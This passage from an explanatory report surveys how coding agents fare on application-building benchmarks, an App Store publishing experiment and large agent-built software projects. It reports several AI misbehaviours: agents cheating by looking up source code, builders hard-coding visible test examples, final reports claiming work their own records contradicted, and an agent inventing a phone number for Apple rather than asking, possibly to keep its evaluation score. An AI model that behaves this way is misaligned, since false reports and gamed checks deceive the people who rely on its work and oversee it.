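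Opus 4.7 was also one of nine models in the first round of ProgramBench, in May 2026, and none of them solved any of the 200 tasks. Opus 4.7 did much better on MirrorCode, which also requires a perfect score. The two benchmarks differ in their set-up as well as their programs. The agent can't see any of ProgramBench's tests, so it has to write its own checks and decide when it has done enough. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task, compared with $251 for gotree. The six-hour limit rarely ended a run, because agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. They may have stopped early because they had no failing tests to show that anything was wrong.

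As with SWE-bench, the models have probably seen much of the original programs' code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs that a model had memorised a program. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helps.

Internet access would be a bigger problem. When Yang and colleagues allowed it but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The figures were 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating afterwards.

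The agents' programs were also structured differently from the originals. Among versions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the typical program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the originals typically had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, and some of the difference may come from features the agents left out. But people find a program harder to change when most of it is in one or two long files, and tests that check only the output can't measure how easy a program is to change.

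### Web applications tested through a browser

Most people who ask an agent for an app describe what they want rather than giving it an existing app to copy, and their descriptions leave a lot open. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains specifications for 100 web applications, 50 public and 50 held out for scoring. Each specification is less than a page long and avoids technical language. One describes "Zeeter", a site where users post short messages, follow one another and search for posts.

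The coding agent has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build the app. A browser agent then signs up, clicks through the pages and fills in forms. Across all the apps, it follows 964 workflows with a total of 10,131 substeps, such as logging in or opening a profile page. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed, and the app's score is the percentage of workflows that pass.

The 90% rule can hide an important fault. Suppose a workflow for the to-do app has ten substeps, and the last one is to delete a task. If everything works except the delete button, the workflow passes. If the same workflow had nine substeps, one failure would lower its score to 89% and it would fail.

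Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard on 7 October 2026 with 92.39%. The best score was 58% when Tran and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference in May. The 92.39% is an average over apps, so it doesn't mean that 92% of the apps were flawless. According to Vals AI, no model consistently delivers apps that pass every test.

A working app could fail the first version of the benchmark, as some of Vals AI's fixes for the current version show. Vals AI gave the browser agent better tools for date pickers and made it better at waiting for a page to respond. It also clarified specifications that had described tested features too vaguely. These changes are one reason not to compare scores across the two versions.

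The scaffold also makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 scored 69.85% in OpenHands, the open-source scaffold that Vals AI uses for most models, and 58.19% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Runs averaged 32 minutes in OpenHands and 12 in Codex, so the model may have scored lower in Codex partly because it stopped sooner. Vals AI reports how long the agents took but not how long a developer would need.

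When Vals AI's staff read the logs, they found several recurring failures:

- Agents lost many turns trying to install the software they needed.
- They built the visible part of the app but never managed to connect it to its database.
- Some kept editing files until time ran out, which left the app broken.
- Others declared the work finished with plenty of time left and without testing it properly.

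The weaker models made most of these mistakes, while the best ones kept going until they had tested that the app worked.

### Applications that are themselves agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build software that contains a language model, such as an agent that translates scientific PDFs or one that fixes bugs. Such software is less predictable than a web page, which should do the same thing every time someone clicks a button, and its author can't list all the situations it will face. The paper calls the coding agent under test the builder, to distinguish it from the agent it delivers.

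In the ten Creation tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. The requirement includes an interface contract, which specifies how to launch the product and what files it must produce. The builder can submit versions, get feedback on the two examples and revise. The evaluators then freeze the product and run it on six hidden cases, which also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

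A product scores zero on a case if it doesn't launch, runs out of time or produces nothing readable. Otherwise, a language model grades what the product did against a list of weighted criteria, with partial credit, up to 100. The ten Editing tasks work much the same way, except that the builder adds features to an existing agent and must not break what it already does.

The best builders averaged 19.1 on Creation and 31.6 on Editing. These are marks, not percentages of tasks solved. Of the 50 Creation runs, 20 scored zero and three scored above 50. In five further tasks, builders had to improve an agent that already worked, and they succeeded in only 13 of 25 runs.

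One recurring problem was that builders fitted their products to the visible examples. Eleven Creation products scored at least 90 on the two examples the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the two examples into its code. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but providing four didn't raise it any further.

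Many products also looked finished but didn't run. In 58.1% of the hidden Creation cases that Wang and colleagues traced, the product failed one of the basic checks, usually because it crashed or timed out. The judge also graded the source code of every Creation product, but its grades barely differed between products that went on to score zero and the rest. Excluding the weakest builder, the averages were 44.2 and 45.8. A model that grades an application by reading its code may therefore be grading little more than appearance.

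A customer also could not always rely on the builder's own account. In 6 of 42 final reports on Creation tasks, the builder claimed to have completed something, but its own records contradicted the claim. In the Editing tasks, one product reported that its run was complete although it had left four of the five required sections empty in every hidden case.

There are several reasons to be careful with these scores:

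- *The judge was also a contestant.* GPT-5.6 Sol graded the Creation tasks, helped to draft them and took part as a builder. It came third with 13.7, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.
- *The products depend on another model.* Every product in a group of tasks runs on the same language model, which makes the comparison between builders fair. A better model inside the products might still raise all the scores.
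- *Results vary between attempts.* The main comparison has one attempt per builder and task. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one Editing task three times, its products scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.
- *Some products may have needed more time.* Wang and colleagues tested this by allowing two and a half times as long per case. No product ran out of time, but the average was still 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

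### Simulated users

In all these benchmarks, the agent gets its instructions at the start and nobody clarifies them later. A real customer would look at an early version and ask for changes. Human testers could do this, but they are slow and expensive. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead.

AgencyBench has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, covering game development, other programming, and research. Each scenario has one to five tasks that build on one another. In one, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and adds features over five tasks. A scenario takes hours to run and about 90 tool calls on average. Programs and language models use the code, screenshots, and recordings to grade the results against criteria that human experts wrote.

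A task passes if the work earns at least 60% of the available marks. If it earns less, the simulated user tells the agent which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%, among models current in late 2025.

To check the simulated user, Li and colleagues had four experts write their own explanations of why the work had failed in 50 sampled runs. Another four experts rated how well the simulated user's feedback agreed with those explanations, giving an average of 4.69 out of 5. In a separate check on 50 tasks, the language-model judges' grades agreed closely with those of human experts.

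These checks show that the feedback was accurate, but not that a real user would have given it. Most people who want a game don't have a complete list of criteria, and they may notice that something is wrong without knowing why. The simulated user is given the grading criteria and tells the agent which ones it failed, which is like telling an agent in SWE-bench which hidden tests its patch failed. An agent that improves after such precise feedback might do less well with a customer who only says that the game feels slow.

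Precise feedback doesn't always work either. In AgentSWE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback on its example cases in all ten Editing tasks. In eight of them, the feedback named a requirement that the final product still violated.

Li and colleagues also use the average number of attempts per task as a measure of autonomy, where fewer attempts mean more autonomy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro both averaged 1.46, although Gemini scored almost ten points lower. Because the simulated user gives up after a fixed number of rounds, the measure counts a task that passes in the last round the same as one that never passes. It also treats every round alike, whether the simulated user pointed out one missing button or explained most of the design.

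No person intervenes in AgencyBench, so an evaluator who counted only human interventions would record none. But the agent does get outside help from feedback, so its score afterward isn't evidence of what it could have done alone.

### Outside the sandbox

A model's skill at fixing issues is a poor guide to how well it builds a whole application. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results as of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 96.2% of the tasks, and the best score was 97%. The same model scored 80.5% on Vibe Code Bench and 13.7 on AgentSWE's Creation tasks. The scales and scaffolds differ, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But a benchmark on which the leading models are nearly perfect can't reveal the failures that appear when an agent has to design a program, decide what to test and judge when it is finished.

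Even benchmarks for whole applications remove many of the obstacles to putting software into use. In Vibe Code Bench, the agent doesn't have to open accounts, because Vals AI sets up the database, payment and email services in advance and supplies the passwords. Payments run in a test mode, so no money changes hands. This setup makes the benchmark fair and repeatable, but an agent could score 100% without showing that it can register with a payment company or prove who owns the business.

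No outside reviewer can reject the app, and no real users depend on it. A browser agent tries the actions in its instructions, while real users also do things nobody planned for. Vals AI lets the public try some of the finished apps, but asks visitors not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password because it can't guarantee that the apps are secure. Benchmarks can also leave speed unmeasured, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass ProgramBench even if it ran orders of magnitude slower than the original.

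Most of these tests also end when the agent delivers its first version, so they don't cover maintenance. AgentSWE's Editing tasks cover one round of changes. SlopCodeBench has agents extend each of 36 programs through a series of checkpoints, 196 in total. The four leading entries on Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed the core tests at 66–74% of checkpoints but met the strictest standard at only 14–16%.

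## A field experiment: publishing an app on Apple's App Store

In early 2026, researchers had an agent build an iPhone app and submit it to the real App Store, where Apple's reviewers would decide whether to accept it. This was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations. Its 17 members come from universities, government, companies and non-profits, and many had already run such evaluations. They plan a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026).

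The team deliberately asked for a simple app. Many benchmarks test whether agents can write code, but few test what a developer has to do once the code works, such as filling in forms, meeting a company's policies and dealing with reviewers.

### What the agent had to do

Getting an app onto the App Store takes several steps besides programming:

1. The developer signs the app with a certificate, which proves who made it, and adds a provisioning profile, a file that authorises the app to run on Apple's devices.
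2. The developer writes a description and prepares screenshots for the app's page in the store.
3. The developer writes a privacy policy and puts it on a public web page.
4. The developer answers Apple's questionnaires about whether the app complies with its rules, and submits the app.
5. Apple's reviewers accept or reject it. After a rejection, the developer has to work out what went wrong, fix it and submit again.
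6. The developer releases the approved app.

The agent was responsible for all of this except the release, because Apple's policy requires a person to make that decision. People also had to set up the Apple developer account, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can register with Apple.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a web browser and keep working on a task for days. It worked on a macOS virtual machine, a simulated Mac running on another computer. The team gave it administrator rights, let it see the screen and click on things, and supplied a Gmail account for writing to Apple and a GitHub account for storing the code and hosting the privacy policy. Few companies would give an agent this much freedom. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw's security risks might stop people from using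 such an agent in practice, even if it can do the work.

The experiment would succeed if the app appeared on the App Store. The team also counted how often someone had to step in, and treated fewer interventions as better performance. The agent could ask for help at any point, and someone checked its progress once a day.

### Preparation and instructions

Before the real attempt, the team did two dry runs, which exposed many faults in the scaffold. Both ended before anything was submitted to Apple, so the published app wasn't the best of several submissions.

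In these runs, the agent mostly typed commands and used the browser. Sometimes a command froze because macOS was waiting for someone to grant permission. The agent then took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it.

The preparation took about eight person-hours and $50 in model usage charges. The time went into configuring the virtual machine, recording the agent's actions and setting up the accounts. For someone who wants to publish a single app, eight hours is a lot compared with the time the agent would save. Someone publishing hundreds would have to do most of it only once.

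The team also had to decide whether to tell the agent about the evaluation. Models often recognise when they are taking a test, and some behave differently as a result. Kapoor and colleagues thought hiding the test was becoming futile, partly because they publish their plans and a future agent could find them online. They told the agent they were evaluating it and would judge it by how often it needed unnecessary help. They also said it was free to hand over some jobs, such as solving a CAPTCHA, because they feared it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

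They argue that an agent's awareness of a test matters less when the test measures capability. An agent that gets the app published has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. This argument is good for the main result but weaker for the number of interventions, because an agent that knows it will lose marks for asking for help can improve its score just by asking less often.

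### Forty-five minutes of work, ten days of waiting

The agent built a simple app for breathing exercises. In about 45 minutes and for about $25, it wrote the code, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, by which time the total cost had reached about $1,000.

Nearly all the money was spent checking whether Apple had replied. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes, but the team had set it to every five. Over ten days, that makes about 2,880 checks, averaging roughly 34 cents each. At the same price per check, the normal setting would have cost about $160. The $1,000 total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of having an agent build and submit an app.

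The cost could have been much higher. At first, the agent handled each check with its entire context, the accumulated record of the task that the model has to process again every time it wakes. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, it began delegating the checks to subagents (separate copies of the model given only a small job) and keeping shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days would have cost $8,400 at the first rate and $720 at the second, so the agent must have spent most of the wait at the lower rate.

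The saving is a small example of what a pass/fail score would miss. It is also only modest evidence of good judgement, since even with the cheaper method the agent checked a slow queue hundreds of times a day.

### The five interventions

People stepped in five times. The most natural reading of the essay by Kapoor and colleagues gives this list:

| What people did | Why it was necessary | Where the cause lay |
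|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor authentication dialog, which confirms a login a second way | Apple blocks clicks generated by software on sensitive dialogs | Apple's requirements |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent had to ask the team to do it | Apple's requirements or the team's set-up |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its daemon, the program that keeps it running in the background, had crashed | The team's set-up |
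| Approved the release of the app | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | Apple's requirements |
| Suggested using login details that the agent already had | The agent couldn't find them | The agent |

The exact split of the first four interventions is uncertain, because neither the essay nor the conference version says how many each cause accounted for. In an appendix to the conference version, Kapoor and colleagues list only three causes: the crash, the approval before release, and Apple's block on sensitive dialogs. They don't list logging in separately. The block may have required two interventions, one for the login and one for the two-factor dialog, which would agree with the essay. The team has released the agent's logs.

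The claim that the agent needed "only a single avoidable manual intervention" depends on how each intervention is classified. The one caused by Apple's block on simulated clicks was clearly unavoidable, because Apple designed the block to keep software out and a more capable agent would have met the same obstacle. The approval before release was equally unavoidable, since the team had reserved that step for a person from the start.

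The crash is harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as an infrastructure failure and acknowledge that this was a judgement call. But OpenClaw was the scaffold, and therefore part of the agent. Leaving the crash out makes sense when evaluating Claude Opus 4.6 alone. A customer who wanted the whole system to run unattended for ten days would include it and count two failures instead of one.

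### The lost login details

The team blamed only one intervention on the agent. After submitting the app, the agent needed access to the Apple developer account to keep checking the review, but it couldn't find the login details the team had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested that it use those details again and deal with the two-factor prompt.

The agent didn't quite follow this advice. It searched its memory for the details but never tried to log in. Instead, it found a key for App Store Connect, Apple's system for managing apps, still in the hidden folder where it expected the key to be. The key let it query the system without logging in, and it went back to checking the queue.

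Kapoor and colleagues regard this as a problem with memory, not with the agent's ability to access the account. The agent solved the problem in its own way once someone replied. But an agent working on a ten-day task also has to keep track of what it has received, and a short benchmark task would be unlikely to test that.

The app was already in Apple's queue when the team member helped, so they didn't help build or submit it. Apple might have approved the app even if the agent had stopped checking. But if Apple had rejected it, the agent would have needed to regain access to learn why and submit a new version.

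### The invented phone number

Apple asked for a phone number on its review form. The agent made one up instead of asking the team, and Apple approved the app anyway. Despite daily checks during the run, the team didn't notice until they reviewed the logs later.

Giving Apple false information didn't add to the five interventions, because nobody intervened. If the agent had asked for a number, someone would have supplied one and the total would have risen to six. By the team's secondary measure, the agent did at least as well by giving false information as it would have by making a reasonable request. A low number of interventions can mean that an agent needed little help or that it failed to ask for help it needed.

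The instructions may have contributed. Kapoor and colleagues suggest, but can't be sure, that the agent may have invented the number because it knew about the evaluation. It had been told that unnecessary requests would count against it, and it may not have been able to tell whether this one was necessary. But it asked for help with the login details under the same instructions, and one run can't show why it asked in one case and not the other. Repeating the task with different instructions would be a better test.

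The false number caused no reported harm, but Apple could not have used it to reach anyone about the app. In response, the team plans to monitor later experiments live, for example by having a second agent flag the first agent's unusual actions. They also warn that they may have missed other problems, since no analysis of such long logs is ever complete.

### What Apple approved

The app works, but its sound switch does nothing. One of the screenshots the agent made for the store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers let both through, along with the phone number.

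Apple's approval is independent evidence in the sense that the team didn't write the rules or control the decision. But it is weak evidence of quality, because it means that the app met Apple's conditions for publication on that occasion, and an app with a broken switch can meet them. The maintainers in METR's study were much stricter than Apple.

The defects don't undermine the main finding, because the team was testing whether the agent could publish an app rather than how well it could program. They would matter a lot to anyone who took "published on the App Store" to mean that the agent had finished a good product. A person who tried the sound switch once would have found the fault, but the agent either didn't try it or didn't notice.

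### A simple app and no rejection

The experiment shows that an agent available in early 2026 could take a simple app from an empty folder to the App Store with very little help after the preparation. The agent faced several unfamiliar obstacles in a row, including certificates, forms and a review system designed partly to keep software out, and a single success proves that such an agent can get past them. Kapoor and colleagues describe the agent as extremely close to automating the whole process, which seems fair for this app and this review.

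It is less clear how the agent would have done with a harder app. An app that takes payments or stores medical records would probably have more ways to break and give Apple more to question. The 45 minutes applies to a small program meant mainly to give the agent something to submit.

The review was also easier than it might have been. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to interpret a complaint, change the app and persuade someone to look again. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how the agent responds to reviewers' criticism, which was part of the task and is among the hardest parts to imitate in a sandbox.

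A single submission cannot show how often the agent would succeed. The dry runs had also removed faults that could have ended an ordinary user's first attempt.

The experiment had no human comparison either. Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* describes a Chicago engineer who had never made an app and used AI tools to publish two. He spent seven weeks building the first and preparing it for the store, and about a week on the second. Those times can't fairly be compared with the agent's 45 minutes, because his apps may well have done much more. His second app had 20,000 downloads, whereas the CRUX team did not try to measure demand for a breathing app.

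### The warning to Apple

The team told Apple's product security staff about the experiment four weeks before publishing the results in April 2026, because the team was worried about spam. If an agent can submit an app for about $25, someone could use agents to submit thousands, and the eight hours of preparation would hardly matter at that scale.

The interventions the team excused still matter for this forecast. It makes sense not to blame the agent when Apple requires a person to approve a release, but a spammer would face the same requirement. Someone with a thousand apps would need to approve a thousand releases, and might have to deal with more login prompts. That is much less work than building the apps, but the publishing wouldn't be fully autonomous.

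Kapoor and colleagues report no reply from Apple, and Apple doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the experiment. The number of new apps was already rising quickly. Small (2026), in *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%*, attributes the increase over a single quarter to people using AI tools that build apps from plain-language descriptions. Apple told reporters that it has no rule against such apps as a group.

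When the CRUX results came out, the team noted that the rate of publication was still well below its 2016 peak, but that may no longer be true. Digital Trends cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of roughly 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, compared with about 890,000 in all of 2016. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) reports a higher figure of more than 1,000 submissions an hour, which was given at WWDC, Apple's annual developer conference. That would be over four million in six months, so it probably includes updates to existing apps and rejected submissions.

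None of these figures separates apps that an agent submitted almost alone from apps that a person made with an AI tool. The engineer in Chicago made an app the second way, and most of the new developers may have too. The surge shows that AI has made apps easier to produce, but it doesn't confirm the team's prediction about autonomous spam.

It may have made the wait for review longer. Apple says that it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours. If that was true when the CRUX agent submitted its app, the ten-day wait put the app in the slowest 10%. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reported in October that several anonymous game studios had seen some reviews take several weeks. Both accounts could be right, since those reviews might all fall in the remaining 10%. A slower review also costs more when an agent checks the queue every five minutes.

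In June, Apple tightened its rule against low-effort apps. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Apple had already told developers to stay out of crowded categories, such as flashlight and fortune-telling apps. The new rule adds more categories, including "simple timers", and Apple says it will accept new apps of these kinds only if they are meaningfully different or better. It may also remove existing ones that developers don't update or that attract no customers. MacRumors doesn't connect the change with CRUX, and the general flood of new apps is enough to explain it.

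The rule doesn't list breathing exercises, but a basic breathing app is close to a simple timer. If someone repeated the experiment under the new wording, Apple might object to the app, and the agent would have to make it more distinctive or argue that Apple should accept it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

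## Large software projects reported by the people who ran them

The breathing app was small enough for one agent to write in 45 minutes. In 2026, several developers reported using agents for programs that would take people months or years. The programs included a compiler, a web browser and a new version of Bun, a programming tool with 22 million monthly downloads.

Nearly everything known about how these projects ran comes from the people who ran them, and most of those people work for companies that sell AI models, coding agents or web hosting. They also chose which projects to write about. But most of them published the code, so outsiders could try to build it, review it and look for security flaws.

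An independent trial a year earlier had gone badly. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (January 2025) describes how staff at the research company Answer.AI gave 20 tasks to Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. They counted 14 failures, three successes and three unclear results. In one task, Devin spent more than a day trying to do something the hosting service didn't support. The tasks were much smaller than the projects below, so the results can't be compared directly. But Answer.AI wasn't selling the agent, and it published the failures along with the successes.

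### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. He wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Coding agents usually stop after a while and wait for a person to reply. Carlini put each agent in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' changes, then released the task. No agent managed the others, and none had internet access.

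Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, for just under $20,000 in model charges. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and compile the video game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

Carlini says the agents worked "without active human intervention", though InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies that claim in its title. Most of his effort went into the environment the agents worked in, especially the tests. He gathered existing test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and watched for mistakes so he could design new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks that stopped them from merging such changes.

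His most important change came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature C compiler that people have developed for decades:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
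2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in that selection.
3. If it fails, the script recompiles some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the suspects.

If one file in 1,000 is at fault and each build rules out half the remaining files, about ten builds will find it. Agents could now look for different bugs in different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those required a further search for pairs.

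Carlini describes changing the tests and the scaffold, not the compiler's code. These changes were still human interventions because he made them during the project. Without the GCC script, the agents might have stayed stuck on the kernel. The project therefore shows that agents can write a compiler when an expert keeps improving their feedback, but it doesn't show that they would have devised that feedback themselves.

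The finished compiler also relied on GCC for part of its job. The code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC for that stage. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.

Even with all optimisations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with them all off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several limitations, but new work often broke something else, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. He had given earlier models the same task. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project.

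Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler toolkit and the Swift programming language, later reviewed the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner also argued that design and stewardship matter more once agents can automate implementation.

### FastRender, a browser built without steering

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". He said the swarm had run for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

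Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he first let the agents coordinate as equals. They waited so long for one another to release tasks that 20 agents got as much done as two or three would have. They also avoided hard problems in favour of small, safe changes. Lin then divided them into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which carried the tasks out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue.

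The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about 2,000 of them ran at once at the peak. Lin reported over a million lines of code, while Truell announced more than three million.

The claim about human intervention seems true of the run itself. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the system could not accept new instructions once it had started and that a person could only stop it.

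People did a lot of work beforehand, though. Lin gave the agents the official standards for web pages and JavaScript, reference pictures to compare with their own output, and separate instructions for different parts of the browser. He found that he had to experiment extensively with the prompts to get agents to coordinate and stay focused. During the research project, which lasted about three weeks, he redesigned the system when earlier versions failed. An engineer who can stop a run, improve the instructions and start again is still steering the agents between runs.

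Two days after Cursor published its account of the browser, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The automatic checks on GitHub were failing too. The blogger found no commit (saved set of changes) among the last 100 that compiled cleanly, and noted that Cursor hadn't identified any version that did.

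Willison disagreed in a discussion on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the agents had been compiling the code and fixing errors throughout, and that people had wrongly taken the failed GitHub checks to mean that it never compiled. He also built and ran the browser himself after Cursor added instructions.

Both accounts may be partly right. Lin deliberately let agents commit work that contained small errors, because making every commit perfect would have slowed everyone down. He also put the peak rate at thousands of commits per hour. Even at 1,000 an hour, the last 100 commits would cover only six minutes and might all fall within one broken period, so a sample of recent commits is weak evidence about the whole week. That wouldn't excuse publishing a version that others couldn't build.

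Truell's announcement also overstated the browser's originality. He said that it had its own system for running JavaScript and a rendering engine written "from scratch", which was misleading. Another forum user, nindalf, found that it used two existing libraries from the browser engine Servo to read web pages and styles, and a third existing library to run JavaScript. nindalf goes too far in dismissing FastRender as little more than Servo, since a browser has many other parts.

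Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries and that his instructions had not specified what they should write themselves. One agent had added the JavaScript library to avoid waiting for other agents to finish their own version. Lin demonstrated the browser with JavaScript switched off, and it could still display pages from Wikipedia and CNN.

### vinext, a web framework rebuilt in a week

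Next.js is a popular framework for building websites. The company Vercel develops it and sells hosting for sites built with it. In February 2026, Vercel's competitor Cloudflare released vinext, which reproduces most of Next.js on top of a different build tool, Vite.

In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes a project that relied on human direction. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. He merged code that passed the tests and, when tests failed, gave Claude the error messages and let it try again. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the reviews. Faulkner regularly had to correct course because some changes looked plausible but didn't match what Next.js does. He also chose the priorities and recognised dead ends.

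Building vinext took more than 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in model charges. Within a week, it covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface, and it had more than 2,000 automated tests, some taken directly from Next.js.

Faulkner called vinext experimental, but he also claimed in his opening paragraph that customers were already running it in production. In *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source*, Gergely complains that readers had to get through more than 1,000 words to learn that the production example was a beta version of a US government website and that vinext had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale.

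Security researchers found problems within days. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes how the security company ran its AI scanner on the code overnight and got 45 findings. A researcher removed false positives and minor issues, then confirmed 24 by hand. The more serious ones included:

- *Mixing up users.* When several people used a site at once, one person's request could receive another's private data. The tests had sent only one request at a time.
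- *Sharing private responses.* The framework could store a response meant for one user and send it to others. Next.js avoids this with a rule that appears in neither its documentation nor its tests.
- *Skipping login checks.* Two parts of the framework could interpret the same web address differently, so the part that checked logins might not recognise a protected page that the other part then displayed.
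- *Leaving routes unprotected.* By default, vinext didn't apply a site's general login check to the addresses that programs use to request data. Next.js does.

Each part of vinext could pass its tests while the combination was unsafe. Next.js's developers had added the rule about private responses after problems on live sites. Similarly, PentesterLab (2026) argues that much of the complexity in programs that read web addresses comes from old security failures that no specification records. An agent working from the documentation and tests had no easy way to learn these lessons.

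Most of the people who reported flaws had something to gain. Hacktron sells security scanning. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch (rauchg), announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities in a competitor's product, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) promotes a code review tool. Still, Vercel and Hacktron independently found some of the same flaws, and Hacktron reports that Cloudflare fixed the ones Hacktron had found.

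A human team might have made similar mistakes. Hacktron says that first versions written by people are just as fragile, but nobody has compared vinext with a first version that engineers wrote from the same tests. The flaws do show that passing tests was far from enough to make vinext safe to use, even with an engineer guiding the work.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and Bun had recurring crashes and memory leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes before a program can run.

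In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes taking 11 days to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimated that a small team would need a year. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He aimed for a close translation that kept the existing design, and left improvements for later. The work went roughly like this:

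1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents checked their conclusions. Sumner read through the results himself.
3. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
4. Up to 64 agents translated the rest. Two further agents reviewed every change, and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked at this stage.
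5. Agents fixed the compiler's errors, got the main commands working, and then worked through the failing tests.

The full translation went wrong within two minutes because agents sharing the same copy of the code ran commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in the instructions and start again. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems like this. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the process that was producing the bad code instead of repairing the code by hand.

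The reviewing agents saw only the code changes, not the reasoning of the agent that made them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the translated code freed memory that another part of the program still needed, then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the error.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* likewise stresses that the rewrite took much more than one prompt. Sumner wrote little of the code, but he knew Bun better than almost anyone. Someone new to Bun might not have noticed when the agents' work was going wrong.

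The evidence of practical use is better for Bun than it was for vinext at launch. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June and starts 10% faster on Linux, and that barely anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any ordinary public release, which he took as convincing evidence that Anthropic was shipping the Rust version.

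His check confirms that people are using the port but doesn't measure how many bugs it has. Anthropic controls Bun, Claude and Claude Code, so it had commercial reasons to adopt the port. It also had a lot to lose, because a serious fault in the port would have affected one of its main products.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

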